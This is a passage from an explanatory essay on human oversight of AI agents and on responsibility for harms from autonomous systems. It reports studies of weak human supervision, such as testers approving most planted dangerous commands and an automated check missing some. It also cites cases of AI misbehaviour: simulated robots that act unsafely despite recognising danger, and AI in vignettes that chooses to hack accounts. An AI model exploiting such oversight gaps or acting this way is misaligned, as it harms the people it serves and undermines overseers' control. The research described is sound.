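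The drop is serious if exposure to AI caused it, because the doctors were very experienced and missed adenomas can turn into cancer. But the study was observational, so something else could explain the drop. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the clinics may have been busier. Losing skill within months also seems fast for doctors who had each done thousands of these examinations. They may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the markers, which would be better described as complacency. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI, and check whether detection recovers after the AI is removed.

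### Better machines, weaker supervisors

As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less able to take over, a problem Mica Endsley calls the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). This does not mean that more reliable systems cause more harm overall.

If an agent makes 10 serious mistakes in every 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches half of them, five get through. If an improved agent makes only one per 1,000 tasks and the supervisor, now bored, catches one in ten, an average of 0.9 get through. That is much safer, even though the supervisor has become nearly useless. But a company that still assumes its supervisor catches half will plan for 0.5 mistakes to get through, when the true number is almost twice that.

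### Do experienced users supervise AI agents better?

Most of this research concerns machines that do one job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents some of the first large-scale data on people supervising general software agents. Much of it is about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands.

Most stretches of work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the threshold for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it reflects not only better models but also factors such as users' growing trust and more ambitious projects.

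As users gained experience, they also let the agent run without any manual approval more often, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when necessary instead of approving every step.

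That is a reasonable interpretation, but the numbers aren't enough to establish it. New users can stop an action by refusing to approve it, while experienced users who have turned off approvals have to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people supervised no better than before. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

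The main gap is that nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. An interruption rate of 9% could be excellent supervision if 10% of turns needed one, but it would be poor if 40% did.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits commercially when customers are comfortable letting agents run unsupervised for long periods. No outsider has the same data. Claude did much of the classification, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. The company acknowledged these limits and that software is unusually easy to test. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

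### An experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, so the number of mistakes to catch was known. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

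An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human reviewers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding them to the automated check would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have assumed the test could do no damage. They probably did worse than careful engineers would on a company's live database. Even so, 13.6% is so low that relying on routine approvals for safety would be unwise. The experiment doesn't show whether the experienced users in the February study, who watch and interrupt, would do better.

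A week after publishing these results, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers, though it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals wear people out, but points out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. One of his worries is a harmless-looking instruction to download a package that then steals data, a danger that a person who approved the instruction would also have missed.

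### Fewer and better-placed approvals

If people stop reading after 50 requests, agents could ask only about decisions that matter. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people think harder about plans than about individual actions. This evidence is indirect, because users may reject a plan over matters of taste, and most individual actions are probably safe to approve.

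The coding company Cursor says that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. This figure doesn't measure whether the interruptions come at the right moments. A convincing test would randomly assign people to receive many or few interruptions and count how many planted errors each group caught.

Designers could also change what the person sees. A physician could decide whether to renew a prescription before seeing the software's recommendation, which would make automation bias less likely and ensure that the physician still makes the choice. But this would save hardly any of the physician's time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) also warns that decision aids can slow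 people down, often without improving accuracy as hoped. Coactive design, which lets people see and adjust parts of a machine's plan, is another option when there is time.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can make supervision easier by asking for help when it is unsure. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to let the user choose between approaches. This fits the idea that people stay aware of a task by making choices in it.

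But the study counted how often the agent asked, and Anthropic accepts that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Like Waymo's cars, an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. Its questions are therefore useful mainly as a supplement to monitoring.

### Limits on how many agents one person oversees

A person's span of control is the number of agents they oversee. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, a supervisor can attend to five others while the first works alone, and so can oversee six in all.

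Six agents is the most that one person could supervise, and a sensible limit would be lower. The calculation leaves no time for breaks, for remembering what each agent was doing, or for finding problems that the agents don't report. It also assumes that no two agents ask for help at the same time.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, notes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. It proposes automating the review, which lets each person supervise more agents but leaves them knowing less about each one. Little direct evidence supports any particular limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise. A hospital or software company would have to find its own limit by gradually increasing the number and measuring how many known errors its supervisors miss.

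### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. According to Lee and Seppelt, some pilots already switch off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills. If exposure to AI did cause the colonoscopy results, they strengthen the case for practice. They don't show that an hour a week without AI would be enough, or even help.

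Practising without the AI on real patients could also harm them if the AI finds growths that doctors miss. Simulators avoid this risk, but they can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of things going wrong.

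Supervisors need new skills as well as old ones. Lee and Seppelt report that 75% of the questions on a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that newer equipment had automated. Interpreting what the equipment showed had become more important, but the exam gave it much less weight. A nurse who supervises a medicine robot needs to know how to give out tablets by hand, and also which tablets the robot tends to confuse.

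Employers can check whether these measures work by planting harmless errors and counting how many their supervisors catch. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail more often, so employers would have to plant errors sparingly. Telling supervisors about each planted error soon afterwards would let them learn from the ones they missed without blaming the system.

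## Who is responsible when a delegated decision does harm?

Even a well-trained supervisor will miss some of a machine's mistakes, and some of those will injure people. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines an excellent care home whose manager, David, has brought in robots that help residents to stand up. Each robot adapts its speed and pressure to the person it is lifting. One day, a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching Tom's shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe, and nobody was obviously careless.

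### Four kinds of responsibility

The robot, the noise and David's decision to use the robot together *caused* the injury. Something can cause harm without being at fault or even having a mind, as a falling branch can. Being *blameworthy* means deserving resentment, criticism or punishment, and it normally requires that someone did wrong and could have known better.

*Owing an explanation* is a separate duty. David should find out what happened and tell Tom, even if David did everything right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect such an account when something goes wrong, and complex systems make it harder to give. *Owing compensation* doesn't require blame either. An insurer that had no part in the harm may have to pay for Tom's treatment.

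Much of the philosophical debate is about blame, but the arguments often conflate different kinds of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame for Tom's injury, someone may still owe him an explanation or money.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

People usually know whom to hold responsible when an ordinary machine does harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. If someone burns their house down while using a candle properly, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. For more complicated devices, an operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the user control of it.

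Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns to gallop to save its battery, and runs into a small child. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors to improve, so these accidents aren't simply programming mistakes.

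The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control everything it does, because it changes in response to what it meets.
3. Its operators can't either, because it may act too fast for them or have information that they lack.
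4. The machine can't be responsible, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. Therefore, when such a machine does harm and nobody has been negligent, nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues mainly for the premises about makers and operators. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) adds an argument about the machine itself. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. But a machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person in danger.

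Sparrow also thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if the weapon learned to make choices they didn't predict. That would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander is a better candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar. But if a future weapon really chooses whom to kill, the officer's orders no longer determine its choice. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to be in control but is too young to be fully responsible.

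Sparrow and Matthias draw opposite conclusions from the responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks that society can't do without learning machines, and that morality and law will have to adapt.

### Do people really lack control and foresight?

Porter tests the premise about control using a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In the theory, a person has *guidance control* over an action if it comes from their own decision-making, responds to the reasons they recognise, and follows those reasons. They have *regulative control* if they could also have prevented the action.

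Tom's robot passes the first part of the test, because David chose to use it and the engineers chose how it would work. It fails the part about reasons, because no carer would treat a lawnmower as a reason to pull harder and the engineers didn't intend the robot to do so. Many accidents aren't like this. Porter also imagines a self-driving car whose sensors don't work properly in dappled sunlight because of an undetected error in its design or training. When that car fails to detect a child, it is still following its designers' reasoning, which was faulty.

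Regulative control is often only nominal. In Porter's example, a car asks its owner, Jacinta, to take over but gives her fewer seconds than she needs. It would be unfair to blame her on the grounds that she could have intervened.

Foresight is limited too, because designers can't write down everything they want a machine to do in a complicated setting. Porter concludes that people sometimes lack control and foresight, but not always. That seems right about control, but the premise about foresight is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm.

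Anyone who builds a lifting robot can predict that it might lift someone too hard, even though nobody could have predicted that a lawnmower and an odd phrase would cause Tom's injury. The company can put a mechanical limit on the force without knowing the trigger. If its robots perform ten million lifts a year and injure someone once in every 100,000 lifts, it can expect about 100 injuries a year, although it can't predict who will be injured.

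Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. But the company needs only statistical knowledge, not a guarantee, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it can be blamed for deciding badly.

### People who accept the risk

The simplest reply to the gap is therefore that designers, owners and commanders remain responsible because they knowingly took a risk. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) makes a similar point about dangerous devices that behave at random. Someone who knowingly uses one can't escape responsibility by saying it was unpredictable.

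This works well when the risk was unreasonable. It also helps identify people who are easy to overlook. If a mental-health app gives bad advice, Popa traces responsibility to its designers and programmers, and possibly also to the clinician who judged that it suited the patient.

The reply is less helpful when the risk was reasonable. Drunk driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, whereas using a well-tested lifting robot is probably a good decision, since staff who lift residents by hand might hurt them or themselves. Accepting a small risk doesn't make David blameworthy when Tom is unlucky.

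Nyholm reports a related argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin about automated cars. All owners who use the same car in the same way impose the same risk, and whose car hits someone is only a matter of luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore have owners share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. That is a fair way to pay for the harm, but many victims will also want someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher calls the absence of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap".

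### A team with a human in charge

Nyholm thinks that people who see a responsibility gap exaggerate how independent machines are. People choose a self-driving car's destination, set the rules it follows, and supervise it, and they can stop or update it. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible.

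To decide which human plays the adult's part, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. Two crashes in 2016 show how the answers can vary. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility, which makes sense because its engineers monitored and updated the car. After a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla maintained that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

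Tesla's position depends on the driver being a capable supervisor. Research on vigilance gives good reason to doubt that, so calling someone the supervisor can't be enough to make them responsible.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, objects that people and machines don't usually act together. Two friends on a walk both intend to walk together, but a car can take someone home without any shared intention. Köhler would treat the machine as an instrument that has some agency, like a police dog. A trainer has to prepare the dog properly and warn users about its dangers, and a handler has to keep it away from bystanders. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog then bites someone.

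This is a better model, because it gives makers and users definite duties and doesn't require the car to have joint intentions. But it has the same limit as the argument about risk. If the trainer and the handler both did everything they should have and the dog still bit a child, we can't tell from their duties whom to blame. Nyholm also leaves open how to divide responsibility between a car's owner and its manufacturer, and what to do about machines that people can no longer control.

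### Denying the gap or welcoming it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that the gap appears only if people view responsibility too narrowly. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons, or imposing consequences on them. These practices are flexible, and Tigard thinks people can extend some of them to machines. For example, engineers might inspect why a robot pulled so hard, then correct it or take it out of service.

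This is sensible advice about what to do with the robot, and it shows that people can still respond to harm when there is no blame. But Tom might want more. A human carer who hurt him could understand what they had done and feel sorry for it. Retraining a robot makes the next lift safer but doesn't give Tom an apology. Someone could accept all of Tigard's points and still think there is a gap in blame.

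Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was justified. People sometimes cope by passing such decisions to someone else, who then carries the burden. A machine could make the decision without suffering from it.

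Relieving the doctor of an impossible choice is a real benefit, and blaming someone for such a choice achieves little. But the hospital would still have to decide how the machine ranks patients. If the ranking systematically disadvantages disabled people, someone should answer for it, even though no doctor chose between the two patients. Managers might also describe an ordinary, avoidable harm as a tragic choice. The die-rolling experiments on delegation suggest that some people like to get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, and they might welcome a responsibility gap for the same reason.

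### Machines as proxies

Porter's own reply starts from delegation. Someone who cooks with an oven is using a tool, but someone who has a meal cooked for them has handed over the decisions. A washing machine is a tool like the oven, because its makers and user specify what it will do. The lifting robot's makers and user give it instructions that leave part of its behaviour open. Porter calls a machine like this a *proxy*, because it acts in a person's place, and calls the people it acts for its *principals*.

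The decision to delegate is made at three levels. Developers build the robot and limit what it can do, regulators approve it, and David's care home deploys it. The robot replaces a carer in the home, but it lifts people according to its developers' ideas. It is therefore a proxy for everyone who designed, approved and deployed it.

The results of delegation are attributable to the principals because they start the activity, the proxy takes a person's place in it, and they authorise the proxy to do so. Starting an activity isn't enough by itself. Someone who organises a cricket match isn't morally responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. But Porter holds that when a proxy acts with its principals' authority, the consequences are as attributable to the principals as if they had acted personally, even if they had lost control by then.

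This does not automatically make them blameworthy. Porter follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in distinguishing between being answerable for an action and deserving blame for it. Principals deserve blame if they were negligent, left moral values out of their risk assessment, or had a purpose that didn't justify imposing the risk. David's purpose was to help residents and spare staff from heavy work, which probably justifies a small risk. Tom's injury is therefore attributable to David, the developers and the regulators, but perhaps nobody is to blame for it.

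This is the most useful of the replies for delegated decisions. It explains why David can't dismiss Tom by saying that the robot did it, even if no one acted badly. It also applies before anything goes wrong, because the principals have to be able to justify the risk when they delegate.

The phrase "as if they had acted personally" seems too strong, though. A regulator who approved a type of robot two years ago has a much weaker connection to Tom's injury than a carer who pulled his arm. Porter accepts that principals share responsibility in different ways, but a court or employer would also need to know how much each bears.

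*Proxy Responsibility* (2026) discusses cases, such as a landlord selling property through an estate agent, in which both the principal and the proxy may be responsible for their contributions. If the agent lies to a buyer, some of the blame falls on the agent. A lifting robot can't share the blame, though Porter allows that future machines might take a small share if they learned to act out of real concern for others. Until then, either the principals take on the machine's share or nobody does, and calling the machine a proxy doesn't settle which would be fair.

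### Meaningful human control

It would be better to design systems so that this problem arises less often. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) build on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to turn that demand into two conditions that any automated system could meet.

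*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. For example, an airbag can meet both, although it inflates too quickly for anyone to approve it.

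| Case | Does it track human reasons? | Can one trace it to a suitable person? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's software renews a prescription in Utah | Partly. It passes many risky cases to a physician, but it can't respond to a diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention. | The company accepts responsibility, but tracing also requires a particular person who understands where the software fails. |
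| Uber's test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe | No. Any careful driver would slow down for someone crossing the road, wherever they crossed. | Only partly to the operator. The engineers who delayed emergency braking understood the danger better. |
| A simulated household robot puts medicine within a baby's reach | No. The models could usually recognise such dangers when asked, but often acted anyway. | Not to a parent who assumes that the robot will refuse. A manufacturer who had seen the test results would be suitable. |
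| A Patriot battery fires at Lieutenant White's aircraft | No. The commander wanted the launchers ready, and the system fired. | Only if the commander, or whoever chose automatic mode, understood that readying the launchers would make it fire. |

The tracking and tracing conditions help because they separate two failures. Engineers can improve tracking by designing the car to account for people who cross outside crosswalks. That would not improve tracing, which might require training the operator better or giving responsibility to an engineer who already understands the system.

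Tracking is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, as when a daughter wants her father's robot to report on him and he wants privacy, because the conditions don't settle whose reasons should count. Both conditions are also matters of degree, so a regulator who adopted them would still have to decide how much tracking is enough.

A more worrying weakness of tracing is that a company could satisfy it on paper by training an employee and having them sign a form accepting responsibility. The employee might understand the system perfectly and still have no power to delay its launch, so a good version of the condition would require authority as well as knowledge.

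### The moral crumple zone

An employee in that position could end up with responsibility that belongs to others. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect its occupants. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

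Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and early accounts emphasised their mistakes. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

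The responsibility gap is the worry that blame may fall on nobody, while the crumple zone is Elish's idea that it often falls on the wrong person. The second problem may be more common in practice, because the public and prosecutors rarely accept that nobody is to blame. In Tempe, for example, only the operator faced criminal charges.

The operator was still at fault because she had neglected her job, even if she also took blame that belonged to others. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful as a reason to look at who designed the operator's job, but it is misleading if people take it to mean that the nearest person is never responsible.

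### How people assign blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's worry. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some versions, the main driver was driving correctly until the second wrongly took over. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

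When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American participants for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Each participant read a story about the hacking of bank accounts and rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the losses, how much they were to blame and how able they were to foresee the outcome. In the first experiment, 50 people blamed an AI more than its user when the user asked it only to make money and it chose to hack. Two further experiments,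 with about 160 people each, varied who decided what and then swapped the roles.

| What happens in the story | Average blame for the person | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to hack accounts, and they do | 87 | 57 |
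| An AI tells a person to make money, and they choose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When a person and an AI both did something wrong, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. This fits the result about shared-control cars. When only one of them chose the crime, participants blamed that one more, but they blamed an AI that chose to hack less than a person who made the same choice.

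The results suggest that the public still blames people for harm after open delegation. A user who asked only for money, an innocent request, got a blame rating of about 50. Oddly, the rating hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, so participants may blame users partly for being involved at all.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not done any. Participants considered the developer a major cause, with average ratings of 78 and 82. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In the fifth, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing.

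Merely describing the machine in more detail made the user seem less responsible, even though participants rated each party separately and could blame one more without blaming another less. This should worry anyone who designs rules about responsibility, because a defendant might benefit from presenting a system as a long chain of components.

These experiments show how people react to short, invented stories, and a jury may decide differently after weeks of evidence. Earlier findings also conflict. Some studies of automated driving found that people blame the human less than the system, while a healthcare study found that they blame both about equally. Even consistent findings would not show that people assign blame fairly.

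### Compensation without blame

Tom can be compensated without anyone settling these arguments. Under ordinary negligence law, he would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability he would not. The European Union has applied a form of strict liability to defective products since 1985, and is about to replace its rules with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024.

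Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

To win, Tom would have to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. In law, this largely removes the excuse that Matthias gives the makers of learning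 machines.

Proving a defect in complicated software could still be very difficult, so courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, which would probably help Tom. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

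The directive also prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, as Doctronic's terms of service tried to do in Utah. But a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Countries may restrict this defence, so liability for unforeseen behaviour could vary across Europe.

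Some people who are harmed will still get no compensation. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so the executive stuck on the 34th floor couldn't use it to claim for a missed deal. A more serious problem is that a machine can do harm without being defective. A program that screens for eye disease may work as well as anyone is entitled to expect and still miss the disease in some patients.

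A no-fault scheme can cover such people. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974. It pays for treatment and part of lost earnings regardless of who was at fault, but people generally can't sue for compensation for the injuries it covers. A country could finance a similar scheme for automated machines by charging manufacturers according to how much harm their products do, which would preserve some incentive to make them safer.

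Victims of weapons have much weaker legal protection. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A US appeals court dismissed claims by some of the victims' families against both the government and companies that helped build Aegis. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, but this payment came from a political settlement rather than a right the families could enforce.

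Paying victims quickly can also make it less likely that anyone finds out what went wrong, because fewer cases reach a court that can order companies to disclose evidence. A fund might pay for Tom's treatment within weeks while nobody works out why the robot pulled so hard. The scheme would therefore need investigators with access to the robot's records, like those who reconstructed the Tempe crash.
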